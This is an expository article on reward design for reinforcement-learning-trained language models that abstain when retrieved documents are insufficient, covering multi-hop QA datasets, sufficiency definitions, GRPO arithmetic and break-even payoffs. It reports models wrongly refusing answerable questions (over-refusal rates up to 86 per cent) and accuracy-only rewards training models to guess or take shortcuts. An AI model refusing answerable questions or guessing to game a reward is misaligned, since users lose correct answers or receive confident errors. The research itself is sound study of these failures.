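# Reward design for abstention and multi-document reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning

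## Answering from documents, declining to answer, and training by reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Many question-answering systems give the model documents along with the question, so that it can use them as well as what it learned in training. To do this reliably, the model has to combine facts from different documents, ignore irrelevant documents, and decline to answer when the documents do not contain enough information. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it writes, is one way to teach these skills.

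*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example of the task: what was the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out? The answer requires two Wikipedia paragraphs. The first, on Mother Love Bone, reports that the singer Andrew Wood died days before the planned release of "Apple". The second, on the album "Return to Olympus", credits the record to Malfunkshun and names Wood as that band's singer. These two paragraphs are the gold documents, the ones labeled in the dataset as needed for the answer. A good model given both takes Wood's name from the first, finds his earlier band in the second and answers "Malfunkshun".

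With eight more paragraphs, say on other Seattle bands of the period, the answer should not change. A model fails if it names one of the other bands or declines to answer because the larger set of paragraphs looks confusing.

In the third version, the "Return to Olympus" paragraph is missing. The documents still identify Wood but don't name his earlier band. A good model declines to answer, even if it learned about Malfunkshun in training, because the task is to answer from the documents. If the Mother Love Bone paragraph were missing instead, a model could guess correctly from half the evidence, because the remaining paragraph mentions a singer who fronted Malfunkshun, later joined Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. Deciding when documents are insufficient is therefore a problem in itself.

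In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) test models in much the same three settings, but in the third they replace all the gold documents instead of just one.

### Retrieval, hops and distractors

Outside a benchmark, a system must find the relevant text before a model can answer from it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks a handful of documents from a large collection and a language model writes an answer from them. *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text* (Qi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the same division of labour in earlier systems, where a retriever narrowed the collection and a reader extracted the answer. A RAG system can use information newer than the model's training without retraining, but its answers depend on the search component, which may bring in useless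 documents or miss a necessary one.

It is easy to miss one when the question is multi-hop, meaning that its answer joins facts from two or more documents in sequence. Yang and colleagues call the linking item, here Andrew Wood, the bridge entity, and the reader has to find it before starting the second look-up. They also count comparisons as multi-hop. Checking whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country takes an article on each band, though neither article leads to the other. The wording of a question does not always show how many hops it needs. Qi and colleagues point out that "In which U.S. state was Facebook founded?" looks like a one-document question, yet no single English Wikipedia page answers it in its main text. In another of their examples, the question is about a toad, *Ingerophrynus gollum*, and the answer is a sales figure on the page for "The Lord of the Rings".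 Their system reads the toad's page before searching for the book.

A simple argument explains why longer chains are harder and why models take shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) supposes that a model gets any one hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model completes a chain of $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, that is 0.81 for two hops and about 0.66 for four. But the model might be able to answer the last hop without the earlier results, with some probability $r$ that does not fall as the chain grows. For example, if a question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of some book, and the documents mention only one satirical novel, the model does not need to find the author. Whenever $r$ exceeds $p^k$, the shortcut is more likely to produce the right answer than working through every hop. An outcome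 reward, which is computed from the final answer alone, cannot distinguish the two routes.

A distractor is a document supplied with the question that does not help to answer it. Dataset builders choose distractors that resemble the real evidence. Yang and colleagues search Wikipedia using the question as the query and keep eight paragraphs that match its wording. Trivedi and colleagues draw distractors from paragraphs that are gold documents for other questions, so that a paragraph's style does not reveal whether it is a distractor. They also remove the intermediate answers from the search query.

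### Declining for lack of grounds

Abstention means declining to answer because the grounds for an answer are missing or too weak. Rajapakse and de Rijke's models abstain by writing a fixed string, NO-RES, while *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts replies such as "I don't know" as abstentions. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept only the supplied documents as grounds. *TruthRL* also trains models that receive no documents, so their only possible grounds are their own memory.

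Papers on question answering often call abstention "refusal", a word that AI developers also use for declining a harmful request. A model that won't help someone break into a bank account declines because of what the answer would make possible, and giving it better documents should not change that. The model that declines the question about Wood's earlier band should answer it once it has the missing paragraph. Both may respond with "I can't answer that", but the two behaviours need different training data and different tests.

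### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The model receives a question with its documents and writes one or more responses. Because it samples its tokens, responses to the same question differ.
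2. A reward function gives each response a number. This can be a few lines of code: Rajapakse and de Rijke have the model place its answer between tags, then check it against the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It can also be a second model that rates text.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what a response to this question would ordinarily earn. What remains is the advantage.
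4. An update to $\theta$ makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable, and those of responses with a negative advantage less so.

The updated model then goes on to the next batch of questions. No one shows it a correct response to copy, so training can only reinforce responses that it already writes at least occasionally. If a model never declines to answer in its samples, the reward has no abstentions to reinforce.

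Most of these systems also limit how much training changes the model, in two ways. The first is clipping, which limits a single update. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction (20 per cent in Rajapakse and de Rijke's runs), moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

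The KL penalty limits drift over the whole of training. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it charges the model for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. In the common version the charge on each token is

$$\beta \,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

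where $\beta$ sets its strength. A token that the reference model would have written with probability 0.2, and that the current model writes with probability 0.4, costs $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the model's own samples, these charges give the divergence.

The penalty is used because a reward only approximates what the designer wants, and a model that can move far from the starting model may find text that scores well but reads badly. If the starting model almost never abstains, the penalty also makes it harder to learn to abstain. Some researchers leave the penalty out of the objective, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

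### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate this work, and the main difference between them is where the baseline comes from.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually receive. Roughly, if the estimate is 0.7 and the response receives a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.3; the full calculation spreads such differences over the tokens. Rajapakse and de Rijke use PPO and obtain the value estimate from an extra output attached to the language model. They add the main reward at the final token and subtract the KL penalty at every token.

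*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, lists two drawbacks of the value function. It is typically another model about the same size as the policy, so it adds to the memory and computation needed for training. It is also hard to train because it must be accurate at every token, while the reward usually comes only at the last one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the alternative that *DeepSeekMath* proposes, drops the value function. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all and uses the group's own average as the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of response $i$ is

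$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a sound step and a lucky one receive equal credit if both end in the right answer. GRPO keeps the clipping, and it moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training objective, where it does not disturb the advantages.

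Suppose the model responds to the question about Wood's earlier band four times, with both gold documents in view. One response gives the correct answer, "Malfunkshun", one says "Pearl Jam", one says "Mother Love Bone" and one abstains. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct response and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes "Malfunkshun" more likely and penalizes the abstention as much as each wrong answer.

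Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the scores makes no difference when only two are possible. Scores of 1, −1, −1, −1 would again give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, because stretching or shifting all the rewards together cancels out. If there is a third score for abstaining, its position between the other two does matter, so the designer has to choose how much to reward abstention.

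If all four responses earn the same reward, whether all 1 or all 0, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator and the standard deviation are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this with a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, so the advantages are zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its description of GRPO. The model then learns nothing about the question from the group, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets such samples aside and updates the model only after collecting a full batch with nonzero advantages.

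Groups like this are common. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on a question, four independent samples earn identical rewards about 66 per cent of the time ($0.9^4 + 0.1^4$). With 64 samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods, because a response's advantage is measured only against the other responses to the same question.

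A larger group does not help when better and worse responses earn the same reward. Wei and colleagues, who train with GRPO, give the example of two responses, one that abstains and one that invents an answer. If every response without a correct answer earns −1, both advantages are zero, and the model gets no signal that one response was better than the other.

Both research groups trained small open models. Rajapakse and de Rijke trained one with 3 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion in their main comparison. The arithmetic above holds at any size, but a much larger model might respond differently to the same rewards.

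### The datasets

The experiments draw repeatedly on the same few collections of questions, most of them built from Wikipedia.

- HotpotQA, from Yang and colleagues, has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of paragraphs; in its distractor setting each question comes with two gold paragraphs and eight distractors.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions generated from templates, each with the chain of facts that leads to the answer.
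- MuSiQue, from Trivedi and colleagues, chains single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops with 20 paragraphs each; a second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an unanswerable twin.
- BeerQA, from Qi and colleagues, merges HotpotQA with the single-paragraph questions of an older dataset, SQuAD, and adds 530 that need at least three pages. Rajapakse and de Rijke, who train on it, describe its questions as multi-hop, but 8,132 of the 14,121 in its development set are single-hop.
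- StrategyQA, from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, has 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose wording does not spell out the reasoning steps; the one in the title takes a comparison of dates.
- QASPER, which *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) introduced, ties each question to a single paper and so tests reading within one long document. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) counts 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers, with 810 of the 7,993 answers marked unanswerable.
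- CRAG has 4,409 questions across five domains, by the count in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It is the closest of these to a live search system: *CRAG* (2024) supplies up to 50 full web pages per question, clutter included, and a simulated search over a database of about 2.6 million entities.

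## When the documents are not enough to answer

Training a model to decline when its documents fall short requires a standard for what counts as enough. Documents are sufficient evidence when together they support one answer to the question without outside facts. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar formal definition, in which a question $Q$ with a context $C$ (the supplied documents) has sufficient context if and only if some answer $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" here means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place as its answer.

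A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, because it only requires that some answer exist. Documents can therefore be sufficient even when the answer they support is wrong. If the "Return to Olympus" paragraph misprinted the name of Andrew Wood's earlier band, the documents would still be sufficient, and a model that repeated the misprint would be wrong.

For multi-hop questions, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, make the test more mechanical. A language model first breaks the question into rules, where each rule $r$ has a set of required facts, $\mathrm{Req}(r)$, and a conclusion, $h(r)$. Starting from the set $X$ of facts that the documents state, the procedure repeats

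$$X \leftarrow X \cup \{h(r) : \mathrm{Req}(r) \subseteq X\}$$

until nothing new appears. The documents are sufficient if $X$ then contains the answer. The question of which of two films came out first has a rule with two required facts, the two release dates, and with only one date the rule never applies. Zhang and Sun also prove that a method which records only links between single facts and the answer cannot work reliably, because it cannot tell "both dates are needed" from "either date will do".

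### Evidence, knowledge and correctness

Sufficiency is easy to confuse with whether the model knows the answer from training and whether its answer would be correct. A researcher can test the first by asking the question with no documents. The second depends on the documents, the model's memory, how well it reads, and luck. Joren and colleagues found that a model can answer correctly with insufficient context, even when it got the same question wrong without documents. Some of these questions asked for a yes or no, or a choice between two bands, so a guess would often succeed. For others, the documents contained part of the chain of facts needed, and the model supplied the rest from memory.

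A model can abstain under either of two policies. Under evidence-based abstention, it declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. Under knowledge-based abstention, it declines when it is unlikely to be right, regardless of what its answer would be based on.

| | The model's answer would be right | The model's answer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents sufficient | Evidence-based: answer. Knowledge-based: answer. | Evidence-based: answer, after a better reading. Knowledge-based: abstain. |
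| Documents insufficient | Evidence-based: abstain. Knowledge-based: answer. | Evidence-based: abstain. Knowledge-based: abstain. |

When the documents are sufficient but the model misreads them, abstaining is a wrongful refusal under the evidence-based policy, even though it avoids a wrong answer.

The harder disagreement is over whether a model should give a correct answer from memory when no document supports it, such as "Malfunkshun" when the paragraph naming Wood's earlier band is missing. Rajapakse and de Rijke train their model to write NO-RES in this case. Joren and colleagues' ideal model answers if the documents and what it learned in training are together enough. When a model answers from memory, the reader cannot trace the answer to a source or tell it from a guess, and the memory may be out of date. But declining loses correct answers, and how many depends heavily on the questions.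 On three standard benchmarks, Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 were right on 35 to 62 per cent of questions with insufficient context. On a more difficult set with hand-made labels, the figure was only 8 to 23 per cent.

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise in which the model may answer from memory if it warns that the documents do not support the answer. The evaluation counts a correct guess without the warning as wrong. This seems better than either strict policy where a product can display the warning. One weakness is that the training reward does not depend on the content of these answers, so it does not encourage accuracy.

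Evaluation is harder when the documents are not enough, because a model may still answer from memory. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a test with the evidence withheld, and for this reason does not treat a definite verdict there as a clear error.

### Hard cases

A missing hop is the clearest case of insufficient evidence, but models handle it badly. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) give the question "When was Parasite's director born?" with one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about an award the film won. Both passages are relevant, but neither gives his birth year. They told 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40 and 99 per cent of 300 examples with insufficient evidence of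 various kinds. The models also refused up to 30 per cent of 300 examples with sufficient evidence.

A question can have several parts, such as who directed "Parasite" and when he was born, and the documents may answer only one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where a model should answer one part and abstain on another. Earlier benchmarks score the answer as a whole, so they cannot reward a model for abstaining on only one part.

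Definitions of sufficient evidence treat conflicting documents differently. Joren and colleagues class contradictory context as insufficient. Under Zhang and Sun's definition, sufficient evidence stays sufficient whatever documents are added. A separate, optional rule makes the system abstain if a rival answer has at least as many supporting passages as the chosen one. Either approach can lead to abstention, but the training labels would differ. Existing systems do poorly on such cases. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a recent fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on either the class for missing evidence or the class for conflicting evidence.

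When a question rests on a false premise, the documents may show that it has no answer. Suppose someone asks which album Andrew Wood recorded after "Apple" came out. The paragraph reporting that he died before its release shows that there is no such album. Answering only "I don't know" would be safe but would leave out what the documents show. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) count questions with false premises as unanswerable, along with those that have missing conditions or internal contradictions, and train the model to explain the problem after it declines. They exclude questions whose meaning is unclear. Joren and colleagues left out the false-premise questions from the one dataset they used that marks them, so their results don't cover this case.

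The condition "without outside facts" is hardest to apply to common knowledge. To work out that Aristotle did not use a laptop, a reader needs his dates and the date of the invention, and must also assume that people cannot use things invented after their death, which no document is likely to state. Zhang and Sun treat comparing dates as a reasoning step computed from stated facts, but that does not cover every assumption behind a question. Joren and colleagues rely on common knowledge in one of their examples. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish his country, because there is a Paris in Texas, but they accept it as sufficient when another sentence describes him taking a train from Paris to Marseille. To reach that answer, the reader has to know that no train runs from Texas to France. Their definition excludes specialised knowledge, but they draw no exact line between common and specialised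 knowledge.

On StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, Rajapakse and de Rijke's trained 3-billion-parameter model refused 55 per cent of questions when given only the gold documents and 86 per cent when distractors were added. They count all of these refusals as wrongful. But they note that the documents do not always state the necessary evidence directly, so if sufficient documents must do so, some of the refusals were right.

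The last hard case is a "distractor" that contains the answer. If a paragraph lists Malfunkshun among Seattle bands without mentioning Wood, the answer appears but the evidence is still insufficient. If the paragraph says that Wood sang for Malfunkshun before joining Mother Love Bone, it supports the answer, and the "distractor" label is wrong. Training on that label would penalize a model for a correct, well-supported answer.

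### Making unanswerable examples

Most question-answering datasets contain few unanswerable questions, so researchers make them from answerable ones. The simplest method is to delete gold documents. This leaves fewer documents, so a model can learn to identify unanswerable questions by counting the documents instead of reading them. Chen and colleagues compared sufficient and insufficient sets of passages from the same source article in IIRC, a dataset of questions with incomplete information. Ranking the sets by number of passages put the sufficient one first 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance.

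Replacing the gold documents keeps the number of documents constant, but the choice of replacement matters. Suppose the designer replaces both paragraphs about Wood with random ones, on a river in Peru and a tax law. The model can then earn the reward for abstaining by checking whether any document mentions the question's subject. This check earns the same reward as looking for the missing fact, so training does not favour the harder skill. In use, a search engine returns documents on the right subject even when they lack the answer, and a model that relies on this check would answer instead of abstaining.

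Chen and colleagues measured how strongly word overlap can signal that a question is answerable, using SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about single passages. They scored each question by the share of its words found in the passage. This separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, at 0.993 where chance is 0.5, but the result was only 0.573 for unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage.

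Rajapakse and de Rijke therefore use near-misses. They rank candidate documents with BM25, a search formula that scores documents by which of the question's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. After excluding the gold documents, they sample replacements from the top 10 to 40 results. Each example has 3 to 20 documents, and the number is the same for every example in a dataset. They don't describe checking that the replacements lack the answer, so their data could contain mislabelled distractors like the one above.

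Zhao and colleagues vary the difficulty by using five retrievers: an oracle that returns the gold passages, BM25, an embedding model that turns text into lists of numbers to compare meanings, the same model with a re-ranking step, and a retriever that picks passages at random.

1. Each retriever returns five passages for every training question.
2. For each retriever separately, a random split assigns half the questions to be answerable and half to be unanswerable.
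3. In the answerable half, if the gold passages are missing, they replace the lowest-ranked ones.
4. In the unanswerable half, distractors replace any gold passages. The number of passages stays at five and the others keep their order.
5. The researchers merge the five sets and remove exact duplicates.

Because each retriever has its own random split, the same question usually appears with both labels. If the five splits are independent, the chance of this is $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 94 per cent. The model therefore can't learn from the questions alone which ones to refuse. Each split is also even, so a model that always answers or always refuses is right on at most half the examples.

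To test the design, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a simpler version, with only gold passages in the answerable half and only randomly chosen distractors in the unanswerable half. Accuracy on 500 HotpotQA questions fell from 81.2 to 78.4 per cent, a difference of 14 questions. The overlap between the evidence the model quoted and the reference evidence fell more, from 70 to 45 on a 100-point scale. The simpler version also removes distractors from the answerable half, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random replacements.

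Without the balancing step, accuracy was slightly higher (82.0 per cent) when the test used a retriever from training, but three points lower with an unfamiliar one. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences this small could be noise.

Both research groups remove all the gold passages from an unanswerable example, so their models are never trained to abstain when one hop is present and another is missing, which is probably the more difficult case. Trivedi and colleagues cover this case in MuSiQue-Full. They make an unanswerable version of a question by picking one of its hops at random and rebuilding the context so that no paragraph, not even a distractor, contains the answer to that hop. They score the two versions as a pair, and a model gets no credit for the pair if it misjudges whether the context is sufficient for either one. A model that reads only one paragraph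 scored 35.7 on the answerable questions alone and 2.3 on the pairs.

Even these twins contain cues to which one is sufficient. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the paragraphs without the question, and it still ranked the sufficient twin first about 76 per cent of the time. One possible cue is that the paragraphs in a complete chain mention one another's subjects.

Zhang and Sun extend the idea of twins to systems that run their own searches. They delete the evidence from the whole collection, not just the prompt, because the system could otherwise find the same fact elsewhere. They then search to confirm that the evidence is gone.

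### How reliable the labels are

Trivedi and colleagues had one author check the labels on 50 random examples from MuSiQue-Full. The author's judgment matched the label in 45 of them (90 per cent). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent, and some of the five mismatches may be the author's mistakes.

Joren and colleagues used a language model as the rater so they could label examples without knowing how the examples were built. They first labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, without looking at reference answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93 per cent of these labels. Labels based on whether the context contained the reference answer matched 81 per cent.

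The same rater judged 55.4 per cent of a sample of 500 MuSiQue questions to have insufficient context, although all 500 came from the half of the dataset built to be answerable. Joren and colleagues cut contexts off at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. In Trivedi and colleagues' tests, human readers given the full set of paragraphs scored 78 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, which would be hard to achieve if more than half the questions lacked the evidence. The 115 hand-labelled cases came from four other datasets, so the 93 per cent may not carry over to MuSiQue's longer chains. The rater probably missed many complete chains. If so, some of the "correct answers on insufficient context" were based on the documents, and the 35 to 62 per cent overstates how often models were right without evidence.

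Labels can also fail because of how a designer uses them. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate answers to 2,000 HotpotQA questions, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 whose context the rater had marked insufficient. Abstentions fell from 9.2 per cent before training to 2 per cent, and wrong answers rose from 44.2 to 56.8 per cent. The rater marked only 44 per cent of the pool they sampled from as having sufficient context, so roughly 700 other training examples would have lacked it but still given the model an answer to copy. They also kept the version of the model with the most correct answers, which favours answering over abstaining.

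Work in 2026 has tried to judge whether documents are sufficient with less computation or more precision. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer that reads the question and documents before any model answers. Across six datasets, it ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 83.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 78.4 per cent for a leading commercial model asked directly. Zhang and Sun's system matched the judgments of a commercial model and could also name what was missing. When a fact had been deleted and the deletion could be traced, the system identified the fact in 87.6 per cent of cases. They prove that the system's decisions are sound if it searches correctly, breaks the question down correctly and matches passages to the right facts, but language models do much of that work.

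*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* counts evidence as sufficient if it includes a complete set marked by human annotators, rather than using an automatic rater. The "sufficient" labels are safer than the "insufficient" ones, since documents outside the marked set may also support an answer.

### Rewards with and without sufficiency labels

Some rewards cannot work without labels. The reward used by Rajapakse and de Rijke requires labels that show when NO-RES is the correct output. Zhao and colleagues' reward depends on labels for the gold passages and the key sentences within them, and they name this dependence as a limitation. Liang and colleagues' reward requires a label for whether each question is answerable and, for the unanswerable ones, a reference explanation of what is missing.

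Other rewards require only a reference answer, so they can be used with any question that has one, whatever documents come with it. *TruthRL*, for example, gives different scores to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. But such rewards give a correct answer from memory the same score as one from the documents, so they train knowledge-based abstention.

Chen and colleagues argue that training with an answer-only reward teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge "regardless of which passages sit in the prompt". They support this with results on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories that no model could have memorized. Four methods that use a model's generated answer to judge whether the documents are sufficient scored 0.503 to 0.520, barely better than chance, while Chen and colleagues' own scorer reached 0.773. This evidence is indirect because it does not test a model trained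 with an answer-only reward.

The argument is also overstated. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time with sufficient documents and 20 per cent without them, document sufficiency strongly predicts whether it will be right, and an answer-only reward encourages the model to use that signal. The signal fails on questions the model can answer from memory. Chen and colleagues also apply the criticism to *GRACE*, but its reward depends on whether the gold passages are present, and a model gets no credit for an answer from memory that it presents as supported by the documents.

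A different weakness of rewards that use sufficiency labels is that they reinforce the labels' errors. If half the examples are labelled "unanswerable" and a tenth of those labels are wrong, 5 per cent of all training examples reward the model for refusing a question that its documents answer. Chen and colleagues suggest using a scorer like theirs to supply the labels, which would remove the need for gold documents. But their scorer ranks about one pair in six wrongly, so a model trained on its judgments would learn from many more errors than the 10 per cent found in MuSiQue's hand check.

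## How much to pay for abstaining

A reward that uses only a reference answer must still give abstention some score. The simplest choice is zero, the same as for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring teaches models to guess. Their argument has four premises, each open to objection.

1. Models will be unsure of some answers. Certain facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there just once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained to imitate that text to get at least 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. Documents could supply the missing facts, but search sometimes fails to find them, and then the model is unsure again.
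2. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked work this way. But benchmarks are tests, and developers can train with a different reward. The premise is true of accuracy-only rewards by definition, but the survey does not show how common those rewards are in training.
3. The model's best guess has some chance $p$ of being right. A guess then scores $p$ on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing always comes out ahead. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attaches the same condition to the argument. It fails when no answer would count as correct, for example because a label marks the documents as insufficient. Guessing and abstaining then tie at 0, so the reward neither teaches guessing nor discourages it.
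4. Training moves the model towards the highest average score. In practice it may move very slowly. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, so only about 2 per cent of groups of eight such guesses contain a correct one. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups.

Whether accuracy-only rewards make models guess therefore depends on how real training runs behave.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used PPO to train each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all meant to be solvable. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: maths word problems, altered competition problems,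 and factual questions such as where all the aliens are.

Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The refusal rate after training was at most 16 per cent in all twelve combinations of model and test set, and 2 per cent or less in nine of them.

These results fit the argument, but because every training problem had an answer, the models may have learned that questions always have answers rather than to guess when unsure. Wei and colleagues trained on questions that their models often could not answer. Abstention also fell to nearly zero with an accuracy-only reward, which makes the argument more convincing.

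### The break-even probability

A designer who wants some abstention has to decide when it should pay. Suppose that correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers earn $R_{\text{correct}}$, $R_{\text{abstain}}$ and $R_{\text{wrong}}$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns on average

$$p\,R_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{wrong}}$$

Abstaining earns $R_{\text{abstain}}$ for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability:

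$$p^* = \frac{R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If the reward for a correct answer is higher than for a wrong one, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ is above $p^*$, and a lower one when $p$ is below $p^*$.

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $r$ | 0 | $r$ |
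| 1 | $r$ | −1 | $(1+r)/2$ |
| 1 | 0 | $-t/(1-t)$ | $t$ |

The last row is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, the numerator is $t/(1-t)$ and the denominator is $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$, so the ratio is $t$. A designer who wants answers only above 90 per cent confidence would charge 9 points for a wrong one. For 75 per cent the penalty is 3. (Their paper prints 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

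Adding a constant to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves $p^*$ unchanged. If each payoff $R$ becomes $cR + b$, the $b$ cancels in both differences and the $c$ cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{(cR_{\text{abstain}} + b) - (cR_{\text{wrong}} + b)}{(cR_{\text{correct}} + b) - (cR_{\text{wrong}} + b)} = p^*$$

Payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer therefore set the same threshold as 1, 0.5 and 0, which come from adding 1 to each payoff and halving. Scaling the payoffs can still affect training in other ways. If the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, as Rajapakse and de Rijke's does, larger payoffs make that penalty relatively weaker.

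GRPO applies the threshold within each group of responses. In the earlier example, four responses to the question about Andrew Wood's first band included one correct answer, two wrong ones and an abstention. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the group's mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.51, each wrong answer gets −0.90, and the abstention gets 0.30, compared with −0.58 under the accuracy-only reward.

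The abstention gains because only one of the three attempted answers was correct, which is below the break-even point of one half. More generally, in a group with both attempts and abstentions, the abstentions have a positive advantage exactly when the share of attempts that are correct is below $p^*$. The model doesn't have to state its confidence for this to work. (Rewards for stated confidence are a separate approach.)

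The formula leaves the choice of $p^*$ open. Ideally, $p^*$ would reflect the harm done by a wrong answer, which is greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and penalty in each question's instructions, as some exams do, so that a single model could adapt to any threshold. They acknowledge that three categories (correct, wrong and abstaining) are too few, because errors differ in seriousness and a model can hedge without abstaining. Most training experiments use one fixed set of rewards instead of stating a threshold, and the model has to find the threshold by trial and error.

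### Testing a three-way reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They call this the ternary reward and the method TruthRL. Their binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. This is the accuracy-only reward on a different scale, so its break-even probability is 0.

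They trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly single-fact questions. Each model answered with retrieved documents and without them, and a 70-billion-parameter model compared the answers with the references. The comparison included six other methods:

- Prompting leaves the model unchanged and asks it to reply "I don't know" when unsure.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the reference answers.
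- R-Tuning does the same, but changes the reference to "I don't know" on questions where none of 256 sampled responses was correct.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model on its own reasoning, choosing samples that end in a correct answer or, for those same out-of-reach questions, in "I don't know".
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses according to human preferences.
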